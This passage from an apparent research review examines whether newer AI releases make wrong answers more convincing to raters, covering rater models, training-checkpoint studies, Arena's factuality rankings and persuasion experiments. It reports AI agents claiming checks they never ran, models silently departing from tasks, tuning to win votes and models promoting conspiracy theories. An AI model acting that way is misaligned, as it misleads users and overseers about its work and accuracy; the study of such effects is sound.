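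| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Average question, average rater | 40% | 50% |
| Question with q = 1, average rater | 64% | 73% |
| Average question, rater with s = 2 | 8% | 12% |

A single release term can therefore correspond to a rise of ten points in one situation and four in another. If B's advantage is larger with lay raters than with specialists even when measured in odds, the model should have a separate release term for each group.

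The rater term is also ambiguous when the data include only ratings of wrong answers, because someone who is good at finding errors looks the same as someone who rejects everything. Analysts can tell them apart by including right answers and giving each rater a separate term for them. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) presents a model of this kind, which estimates how well each rater recognises both kinds of item. It allows items to differ in difficulty, in how sharply they separate good raters from poor ones, and in how easily a rater can guess them.

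#### What the release term can identify

If the same raters judge both releases' wrong answers to the same questions, the release term estimates how much more likely they are to approve B's than A's. In the example with easy and hard questions, it would be close to zero because raters approved wrong answers to each kind of question at the same rate for both releases.

Without that overlap, the estimate depends on assumptions. If one set of raters judged only A's answers and another only B's, a higher approval rate for one release could come from its answers or from more lenient raters, and the data wouldn't show which. Similarly, if only B got a question wrong, we can't observe directly how raters would have judged a wrong answer from A.

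Statistical software can hide this weakness. The mixed-effects regression described earlier usually treats the question terms as random draws from one bell curve, unrelated to the release. But if B fails mostly on questions where errors are hard to spot, the questions it gets wrong are not a random draw. When each question has few ratings, the regression pulls the estimated difficulty of these questions towards the average and attributes some of the difference to B's release term. Analysts can check for this by refitting the regression to questions that both releases got wrong.

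Ratings alone can't show why B's errors are more convincing, even in a perfectly designed study. Each wrong answer comes from one release, so a term for how well hidden its mistake is would vary along with the release. If B's mistakes are better hidden on average, the statistical model counts this as an effect of B, just as it would if B had presented the same mistakes more persuasively. More ratings make the estimate more precise but don't separate these explanations. Separating them requires other information, such as the types of mistake or how the developer trained B.

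### Estimates from real data

Most uses of item response theory in AI evaluation concern how well models answer questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used language models' results to estimate how hard each question was to answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions, and could predict a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions. Its methods could also detect unannounced changes to a model, which would help evaluators confirm which version they tested. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, examined 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and found many shortcomings in how the benchmarks measure ability.

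*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues that item response models can recover the true ranking when systems answer different questions and simple averages mislead. But several of its tests used data simulated from the same kind of model, which gave the method an advantage it may not have with real results.

AI data fit the usual conditions of item response theory poorly. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that examiners typically have many students and few questions, whereas AI benchmarks have few models and far more questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of people. A model of human approval has the same problem if only a few people rate each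 answer. With three raters and a true approval rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate for a single answer is 29 percentage points.

The most direct estimates of checking difficulty come from Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*. They had 17 AI models grade students' short answers to science questions against a reference answer. Their statistical model of whether each grade was correct includes a term for how well a grader does on a particular question, which would also suit a human rater who knows one topic well. Difficulty estimates from two random halves of the graders had a correlation of 0.79, while estimates of the graders' ability from two halves of the answers agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99. These results suggest that checking difficulty can be measured, but less precisely than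 the graders' ability.

Student answers that differed more in meaning from the reference answer tended to be harder to grade. Among these difficult answers, graders often marked partly correct ones as fully correct. If human raters of AI answers do the same, a release will have a higher false approval rate when a larger share of its mistakes are partly correct, regardless of its style.

AI graders can't simply replace people in such a model, even with a correction for severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted many-facet models to ratings of hate speech by nine language models. The AI raters differed from people in overall severity, in how they treated individual items, and in how they used the rating scale. A single severity adjustment for each judge would leave the last two differences in place.

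*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the approach to 6,312 existing human ratings of news article summaries. Fifteen people had scored summaries from 19 sources, including several AI models and human writers. In the raw averages, T5 scored highest among the AI models. After the researchers adjusted for how harshly each rater scored and for raters' tendency to stick to the middle of the scale, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Harsh raters had scored at least one of those two models.

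The result shows how much the choice of raters can affect a ranking, but the ratings measured quality, so they can't show whether people missed more errors. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept. They fitted a separate model to each source, which makes comparisons between sources less secure. They had tried a single model with a term for the source, equivalent to the release term here, but couldn't estimate it from the data. Evaluators who want that term need to plan, before collecting any ratings, for each rater to judge wrong answers from both releases and for several raters to judge each answer.

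## What can open models with saved checkpoints reveal?

Raters can judge two releases in the same session only if somebody can still run both. Companies retire or replace closed models, and answers stored from an old version cover only the questions evaluators asked at the time. Anyone can download and keep an open model's weights (parameters), so evaluators can put today's questions to every version. They can then give one panel of raters all the answers at once, mixed and unlabelled, which removes rater drift.

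Some developers also publish checkpoints from between the stages of training. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints of one model isolates the effect of the stage between them, which is harder with two finished releases because they usually differ in size, data and method all at once. Wen and colleagues compared two checkpoints, one from before RLHF and one from after. Comparing a longer sequence could show which stage makes wrong answers more convincing.

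### Which families publish their stages?

A base model only continues text. Developers usually give it supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then preference training, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally training on verifiable rewards.

The Allen Institute for AI has published model weights from separate training stages since its first OLMo model. *OLMo* (2024) describes weights saved after SFT and again after DPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adds thousands of intermediate checkpoints and a final training stage with verifiable rewards, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of every stage, checkpoint and data point. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the checkpoints of several model families, up to OLMo 3.1, and records the exact snapshot of each so that others can load the same files.

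| Family (billions of parameters) | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OLMo (7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zephyr β (7) | Mistral 7B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tülu 2 (7, 13) | Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tülu 3 (8, 70) | Llama 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13, 32) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OLMo 3 (7) and 3.1 (32) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
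| SmolLM3 (3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but a separate final release |
| Apertus 1.5 (8, 70) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before preference training |

Pythia, an older family often used to study training, has checkpoints from pretraining only, so it can't help here.

Apertus is a Swiss project led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that the project trains its models on verifiable rewards first and on preferences afterwards, the reverse of the order in Tülu 3 and OLMo. One more stage then aligns the smaller model with a published charter of principles.

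### A retrospective study

Nobody needs to train a new model for a study of this kind. It could run as follows:

1. Choose at least one family with each order of training, and record the exact version of every checkpoint.
2. Write new questions with verified answers, hard enough that every checkpoint gets many of them wrong. Published questions may be in the training data of the later models.
3. Give every checkpoint the same questions, background material, instructions and length limit, and store the answers.
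4. Sort the answers into right, wrong and declined, without knowing which checkpoint produced them.
5. Have one panel judge answers from all stages in random order, with no rater seeing the same question twice.
6. Compare false approval rates between neighbouring stages on the questions that both got wrong, and report correctness and approval of right answers beside them.

Base models are hard to include. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 15 pairs of base and tuned models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They put two worked examples in every prompt, and had the models mark where an answer ended because base models often carried on and invented further questions. Raters would easily recognise such output, so the human comparison should probably start after SFT.

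That leaves three checkpoints and two comparisons. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, each comparison can carry a risk of at most 2.5%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% then takes about 465 wrong answers per checkpoint instead of 385. With as many right answers mixed in, the panel would give 2,790 verdicts, which would take about 140 hours at three minutes each. Small models produce plenty of wrong answers. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Tülu 3.1 8B got only 40% of questions right on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, after preference training. At that rate, about 770 questions would yield 465 wrong answers.

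If preference training makes errors more convincing, the false approval rate should jump at that stage, wherever it comes in the sequence. Suppose the rate is 40% after SFT and 52% at the end. The three explanations below predict different values in between:

| Cause of the rise | SFT → preferences → verifiable rewards (Tülu 3, OLMo) | SFT → verifiable rewards → preferences (Apertus 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
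| Preference training | 40% → 52% → 52% | 40% → 40% → 52% |
| Verifiable rewards | 40% → 40% → 52% | 40% → 52% → 52% |
| Any further training | 40% → 46% → 52% | 40% → 46% → 52% |

A rate that is already high after SFT and then stays flat would point to the imitation of polished answers instead.

A jump at the preference stage wouldn't show which part of that stage caused it. The model might have learned from raters' mistakes, or just from longer answers. The raters may not have been human, since the Apertus team used an AI judge to help build its preference pairs. To find out what caused the jump, researchers can return to the saved SFT checkpoint and repeat the preference stage with one change, such as using only pairs in which the preferred answer is correct. If errors still become just as convincing, mistaken approvals weren't the cause.

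*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a comparable experiment in which models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. When 2,000 correctly labelled news examples were added to otherwise identical fine-tuning data, the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgements of chat messages came out backwards. The same training can have opposite effects on different texts, so a retrospective study should cover several kinds of task.

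### The nearest precedent

Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied how reliability changes as models grow, comparing ten GPT, ten LLaMA and twelve BLOOM models. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and did practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million replies. Tuned models gave more right answers and more wrong answers than untuned ones, because they declined or failed to answer much less often.

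Some of that change was an improvement. When the untuned models "avoided" a question, they often produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer, and few users would want that back. But unlike gibberish, a plausible wrong answer can mislead a rater.

The study can't attribute the change to human approval. It includes nine pairs of tuned and untuned models with the same pretraining, but the tuned models in the six BLOOM pairs were fine-tuned on many tasks without human feedback. Only the three tuned LLaMA 2 models had RLHF, and they also had supervised and safety training. Without checkpoints saved between these steps, researchers can't separate their effects.

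Zhou and colleagues also had people, mostly non-experts recruited online, judge whether replies were correct, incorrect or avoidant. The participants misjudged 10 to 40% of the answers, according to Futurism. They approved wrong answers rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. They could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them.

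This part of the study shows that people approve many wrong answers at most levels of difficulty. It is often taken to mean that people also miss more errors as models advance, but the article does not show this, because it plots the raters' mistakes by difficulty rather than by model or release date. Zhou and colleagues have published the participants' responses, so a reanalysis by model may be possible.

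### What later work found on newer models

In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected failures by o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest tasks, the o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The examples were hand-picked and no human raters judged them, so they show that such failures persisted but not how common or convincing they were.

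Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models more systematically in *AbstentionBench*, which contains over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, such as a dosage question that leaves out the patient's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the versions they were built from, and often invented the missing information.

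Other evidence is more favourable. Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models were also more reliable on their cleaned-up benchmarks, and some made no mistakes on a few of the tests. Faulty questions and answer keys had caused many of the apparent errors on the original versions, though they can't explain the mistakes models make when adding numbers. Gemini 4 Argon also gave few wrong answers in the factual recall test described earlier, which shows that models don't inevitably move from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly.

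Moros-Daval, a member of the 2024 team, proposes in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025) that a model should reply "I don't know" whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. Telling the model the threshold may not work by itself. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 checkpoints from OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Instructing the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed it by less than one percentage point. A small difference in the instructions could therefore change which wrong answers raters see in a retrospective study.

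### Evidence from one stage to the next

The closest thing to the retrospective study so far is *Justified or Just Convincing?*, which compares Tülu 3.1 8B after SFT and after preference training. Three AI models acted as raters, and a verifiability score summarises how well they could check the answers:

| Test | Correctness rate | Verifiability score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66% → 82% | 0.85 → 0.82 |
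| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 31% → 45% | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60% → 64% | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 34% → 40% | 0.66 → 0.68 |

Preference training made the model more accurate on all four tests, and its answers became slightly harder to check on one test and slightly easier on the other three. This is evidence against a large general effect on how easy answers are to check, at least for AI raters. But the score for ease of checking is an average of four components. One component fell on all four tests and another rose on all four, so the average hides changes that partly cancel out.

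Preference training looks worse on measures of confidence. Moon gave the checkpoints 500 multiple-choice questions and subtracted the share they got right from the average probability they gave to their chosen options. The difference, which measures overconfidence, rose by 9.3 percentage points between SFT and preference training. It rose in all four families, while accuracy hardly changed. The probabilities became more extreme but separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. Raters don't see these probabilities, so the result matters for approval only if the wording of the answers also became more confident.

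*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests Tülu 3 8B after every training stage on about 22,000 questions with answers of roughly three tokens. Confident errors made up 0.28% of answers from the base model, 1.16% after SFT, about 2.8% after preference training and 3.83% after training with verifiable rewards. SFT caused the largest relative increase, quadrupling the rate, while preference training added the most percentage points. Human approval can't explain the whole increase, because the final stage rewards only verified success and still added about one point.

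Kirichenko and colleagues also found that Tülu 3's ability to recognise questions it shouldn't answer mostly improved during SFT and preference training, then declined during the final stage, when it was trained on verifiable rewards. They suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers discourages the model from expressing uncertainty. If so, the shift towards verifiable rewards could reduce one cause of approved errors but worsen another, overconfidence.

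*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a sharper change in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. On safety-related topics, the share of answers that silently departed from the assigned task rose from 6.2% after SFT to 46.9% after preference training. The main change was that the model departed from the task seven times as often, while the share of departures that were silent rose only from about 68% to about 74%. The paper concludes that preference training removes the disclaimers that would have made these departures visible, but in its own data 90.9% of answers were faithful to the task after SFT, so there were very few disclaimers to remove.

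Some changes happen before preference training. Laubrock found that post-training made models worse on average at recognising AI-written text, and in the two models he could follow through the stages, the change came during SFT. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that quirks Tülu 3 picked up during SFT sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in later stages, in ways the researchers could not predict. A jump in one model family is therefore weak evidence about other families.

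### Limits of the retrospective approach

Most of these models have between one and 32 billion parameters, and none in the table has more than 70 billion. The leading closed models of late 2026 are far more capable and probably go through much more reinforcement learning, so their remaining errors may differ in kind. But small models are useful because they make many mistakes on questions that an ordinary rater can judge in a few minutes.

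The four families are also less independent than they look. Moon notes that OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 share nearly the same post-training recipe, and that the preference data for all four families effectively comes from two sources. A jump in all four would therefore be closer to two confirmations than to four. Comparing the finished versions of OLMo, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 would cover a real sequence of releases. That comparison could reveal a trend but not explain it, because the training data and methods changed between releases.

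Finally, today's raters can't reproduce past judgements. Suppose people approved 50% of an old model's wrong answers when it came out, but now approve only 35% of them because they have learned to recognise its style. If they approve 50% of a new model's wrong answers, a retrospective study will show a rise of 15 points, although each model misled its own users equally often. The 15 points measure how much more convincing the new model is to present-day raters. Measuring how often people were misled at the time requires verdicts from that time. The problem is smaller for checkpoints of a single model, which developers usually produce within months of one another.

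## What do public preference rankings show across releases?

Public rankings cover the leading closed models, which checkpoint studies can't examine. Arena (formerly LMArena) has collected votes since 2023 and began scoring the accuracy of models' claims in July 2026. Some newer models have won more votes than their predecessors while making less accurate claims. But the votes record preferences, so these rankings offer only indirect evidence about the gap between approval and correctness.

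### From votes to ratings

Arena calls each side-by-side comparison a battle. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes on named models don't count. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. The fit assumes that models don't change, so it can place old and new releases on one scale even if they were never compared in a battle.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and no OpenAI model was in the top 15. All 15 were within 34 points of one another, so Gemini 4 Carbon's expected win rate against the model in 15th place was only about 55%.

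Newer models don't always rate higher. Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena added in February, had 1,503 points at its high setting, while Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, had 1,502. A one-point difference isn't meaningful. In September the two leading models had margins of error of four or five points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings. The top position can also depend on very few votes. MIT's *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) describes a ranking in which removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed the leader. On a platform with expert annotators, changing the leader required removing 83 of 2,575 votes.

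The mix of prompts changes too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the ratings have included battles that Arena inserts into ordinary chats. These battles tend to have longer and harder prompts, and more of them involve programming. A model that is especially good at programming gains when such prompts become more common, but harder prompts don't automatically lower a new model's rating, because both models in a battle get the same prompt. Arena also found that votes from the inserted battles were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the developer whose model had written the earlier replies, so it added terms to the fit to correct for both biases.

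### Correcting for style

Voters tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Arena's style control tries to remove this advantage, and *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models by the same method, notes that it has been the default view since May 2025. With style control, the predicted chance that voters prefer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = (r_A − r_B) × ln 10 / 400 + γ·z

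Here r_A and r_B are the two ratings, z lists the differences in style between the answers, and γ contains the weight that voters give to each difference. The fit estimates γ and the ratings together from the votes. If A's answers are longer than B's by enough to make γ·z equal 0.2, the extra length is worth about 35 points to A (0.2 × 400 / ln 10), which style control removes.

Style control doesn't check facts, so a short, plain, false answer receives no penalty. A long answer may win because it contains more useful information, in which case the correction takes away points the model deserved. The correction also covers only features that someone has chosen to measure, which don't include invented statistics. The same correction doesn't suit every task. In August 2025, Arena turned style control off by default for answers based on web searches because style affected those votes differently.

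### Checking the claims

For its factuality project, Arena measured errors directly, in four steps:

1. It drew a random sample of about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles.
2. It split the answers into individual claims and kept those that were objective, unambiguous and possible to verify on the web. The president's age qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job doesn't.
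3. AI search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena adjusted these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.
4. It averaged the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average won the battle on facts, and a larger lead counted as a stronger win.

The agents judged more than two million claims, finding about 87% true in text battles and 89% in search battles. But search answers contained nearly ten claims each, compared with five in text answers, so the average search answer had about one false claim and the average text answer about 0.65. If errors were independent, about half of text answers with five claims and two-thirds of search answers with ten would contain at least one false claim. The real shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

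Arena then combines votes and facts in one rating. It looks for the ratings r that minimise

loss = (1 − w) × L_votes(r) + w × L_facts(r) + a small ridge penalty

L_votes measures how badly the ratings predict people's votes, and L_facts measures how badly they predict the results of the fact checks. Both are the standard Bradley–Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the ratings give to the observed result. The ridge penalty discourages extreme ratings. The weight w sets the balance between votes and fact checks, from only votes at 0 to only fact checks at 1, and defaults to 0.25. Visitors see the combined ranking only if they select it.

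A vote usually has a clear winner, whereas a fact check produces a result between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(t_A − t_B)/T)

Here t_A and t_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, and T controls how much a difference between them counts. If T were 0.1, averages of 95% and 85% would give A 0.73 of a win. Arena chooses T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. Because those votes are mostly all or nothing, a modest difference in accuracy can count as a large part of a win. A model can therefore lead by many factuality points without having a much larger share of true claims.

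Special rules apply when an answer makes no checkable claims:

| Which answers make checkable claims? | Result of the fact check |
|---|---|
| Both | y, as calculated above |
| Only one, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false overall | That answer loses |
| Neither | None, but the vote still counts |

A model that never made a checkable claim could not lose on facts, so Arena relies on voters to penalise unhelpful answers. The same error also counts differently depending on the opponent. For example, an answer with four true claims and one false one would presumably tie with an answer that made no claims, but it would get only about 0.12 of a win against an answer with five true claims if T were 0.1.

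### More votes, less accurate claims

Arena found in July that preference scores had been rising for nearly all developers, but only OpenAI's flagship models had steadily become more factual. Google's and Anthropic's factuality scores had stayed roughly level over the past year. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had improved its factuality with recent releases, and so had Meta, from a lower starting point. Across models, preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation.

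Comparing particular releases makes the pattern clearer. The table sets each model's place in the November vote ranking beside Arena's July findings on factuality:

| Older → newer model | Place by votes | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 → Grok 4.1 | 160th → 69th | Much lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 95th → 24th | Lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 54th → 13th | Lower |

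The declines for Gemini and Claude may be small, since Arena also describes both developers as roughly level. Grok's decline appears larger, because Arena reports that the Grok 4.1 models "heavily regressed" in factuality.

In other releases, accuracy improved without a matching gain in votes. Grok 4.3 made more accurate claims than Grok 4.1, but voters liked it far less. Claude Opus 4.8 was more factual than earlier versions of Opus, yet it was missing from November's top 15, which included versions 4.6 and 4.7. Voters evidently reward qualities other than accuracy, and some developers have gained votes by improving those qualities.

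This is the closest public data come to showing approval outpacing correctness in leading models, but it doesn't show that voters ignore errors. Refusals contain no false claims and usually lose the vote, which alone weakens the correlation between the two scores. Newer models may also attempt more detailed claims, which are easier to get wrong.

The July findings predate Gemini 4 and GPT-6, and Arena had listed no revision of the factuality method in its changelog by late October. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often AI agents act without permission, attribute things falsely or report work they haven't done. Arena compared 27 models in 90,000 sessions and reported improvement from one generation to the next, although even leading models sometimes claimed to have done checks they hadn't. This improvement is evidence against a general trend towards more misleading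 models, at least in agents' work.

### True claims and right answers

An answer can consist mostly of true claims and still be wrong. Suppose one answer gives nine accurate background facts and a false conclusion, and another gives the right conclusion but gets one of its three supporting details wrong. A fact check that scores answers by their share of true claims would rank the first higher, at 90% to 75%.

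The method also misses errors that a web search can't reveal. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a model reporting that it ran all the tests and they passed, when it ran none. It also describes the checking as "very pedantic", so some of the errors counted may not matter to users.

AI search agents make mistakes too. If they tend to make the same mistakes as one developer's models, as AI judges often do, they will accept more of that developer's false claims. A claim that was true when an older model made it may also be false by the time an agent checks it. That would make the newer model look better by comparison, so it can't explain the declines in the table.

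Subtracting one of these relative scores from the other wouldn't give the gap between approval and correctness. Arena could test for it more directly, because it has both a vote and a fact check for each battle in its sample. For each release, it could take the battles in which that model's answer was clearly less accurate and report how often voters chose that answer anyway. If that share rose from one release to the next, against the same opponents and with the same difference in accuracy, the newer model's errors would be losing it fewer votes.

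Arena also has a financial interest in its rankings because it sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. By June 2026 this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Nothing suggests that this interest shaped the factuality results, some of which are unflattering to large developers. Still, the evidence for the trend would be stronger if a group without such customers repeated the checks.

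### Choosing the version that wins votes

Developers can raise a rating without improving correctness by testing several versions in private and releasing the one with the most votes. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million battles and found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

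Part of the advantage is luck. If 50 identical versions each receive 3,000 votes, random error alone will put one of them well above its true rating. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates this effect at about 11 points and says that it disappears as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since the standard error of a rating after 3,000 votes is about 6 points and the highest of 50 ratings should be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. LMArena also objects that a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores.

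But versions usually do differ, and new votes don't remove a real difference in appeal. If the true ratings of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 15 points, the best would be about 30 points above the average, nearly the whole range of the current top 15. LMArena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. It is a problem for a study of approval, because "best" here means the model voters like most. If all 27 versions were equally accurate, choosing the best-liked one would raise the preference rating without improving correctness.

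Votes and prompts can also serve as training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure human votes. The objection is fair, but human votes can also serve as a training signal, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

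Arena has since started to publish a list of retired models and to mark the rating of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several private versions, and Arena shares conversations from those tests with them. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that any ranking based on the Bradley–Terry model remains open to manipulation, however impartially its organisers run it.

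### Llama 4 and the tuned model

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but Arena's leaderboard listed a different, experimental version. Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the released version to the leaderboard and tightened its policy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview that the released model had no such tuning, "so it's further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

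The difference between the experimental and released versions of Maverick was large. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, the experimental version scored 1,067 points, about level with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,061. In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 161st in the text ranking and the released Maverick was 260th.

This is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but weaker evidence about errors, since nobody seems to have compared how often the two versions were right. The experimental version may have won by being chattier while making the same mistakes as the released one. A month later, Arena made style control the default, which would now remove part of such an advantage.

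### A competitor's recount

Surge AI, a data company that competes with Arena, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It accuses voters of skimming for two seconds and choosing whatever looks impressive. In one of its two examples, the winning answer contained the false claim that a nine-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's area of about 64.

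Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, how many people reviewed them or how often the reviewers agreed. Two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree half the time, so a 52% disagreement rate would mean the votes carried no information about answer quality as Surge AI judged it. That could happen if most of the 500 pairs were nearly equal in quality, or if Surge AI had picked doubtful votes to review. The examples show that false answers sometimes win, but the 52% figure doesn't measure how often.

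## When does a widening gap mean that models are learning to look convincing?

People may prefer a new release whose claims are less accurate, and approval may rise faster than correctness. Neither result shows by itself that the model has learned to look convincing. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Approval rose faster than correctness.
2. The questions, raters and other conditions of the test stayed the same.
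3. Approval rose because of how the newer release presents its wrong answers.
4. Training produced this presentation because it won approval.

Approval can outpace correctness for harmless reasons, such as clearer explanations of right answers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and raters approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If raters approve 90% of its successor's right answers and nothing else changes, the gap (approval minus correctness) goes from −9 points to +5, yet raters misjudge only 19% of answers instead of 33%. An argument that models are learning to look convincing must therefore start from evidence that raters approve a larger share of wrong answers, ideally of matched wrong answers.

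Whether raters learn about their own mistakes may affect how easily a model convinces them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI model. The model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. People who saw the right answer after each discussion learned to follow a consistently right model more often (67% of the time) than a consistently wrong one (21%). Without this feedback, people followed the consistently wrong model 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, but the difference was not reliable. Raters who learn the answers between rounds may therefore become stricter, which would make a later release look less convincing than it is. The simplest precaution is to give no feedback until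 the whole study is over.

### Rival explanations

Even under fixed conditions, raters may approve more wrong answers for reasons unrelated to presentation. The table lists the main alternative explanations, with presentation in the last row for comparison.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Measurement that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers now fall on harder questions | False approval rises overall, but not on questions that both releases got wrong | Compare matched wrong answers |
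| The remaining errors are subtler | False approval rises on matched wrong answers, but not between errors of the same type | Label each error's type, then rewrite the answers in one style |
| Raters have become more lenient | Approval of the older release's stored answers rises too | Re-rate stored answers, or mix both releases in one session |
| The model declines fewer questions | The extra approved errors are on questions that the older release declined | Report coverage, and compare questions that both releases answered |
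| The key contains errors | Specialists approve many of the supposedly wrong answers | Have independent experts recheck answers marked wrong |
| The answers have real merits outside the key | Raters find the answer useful but know that its conclusion is wrong | Ask separately about the conclusion and the rest of the answer |
| Presentation is more convincing | False approval rises on matched wrong answers, and the rise shrinks in a plain style | Rewrite the answers in one style |

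It is easy to overlook merits that the answer key doesn't cover. An answer about a tax bill might get the amount wrong but correctly warn that the payment is due on Friday. A rater may approve the answer because of that warning, and a release that gives more such warnings has become more useful rather than more misleading.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so evaluators should estimate how many points of the gap each one accounts for. It helps to correct the answer key first, because its errors distort every other comparison, and then set aside questions that either release declined to answer.

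### Does the truth persuade better?

Recent experiments on AI persuasion found no dependable advantage for accurate arguments. If accurate arguments always persuaded people best, training for approval would do little harm, because models would have to become more accurate to win more approval.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. In one experiment, although about nine in ten of the theories were false, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against.

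Truth did have some advantages. In another experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points but still lowered it about as much as before. The smaller increase was partly due to the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 usually followed the instruction to promote a theory and raised belief by 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory and lowered belief by 14.

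Accurate statements can also mislead. In the quarter of GPT-4o's pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 11.5 points.

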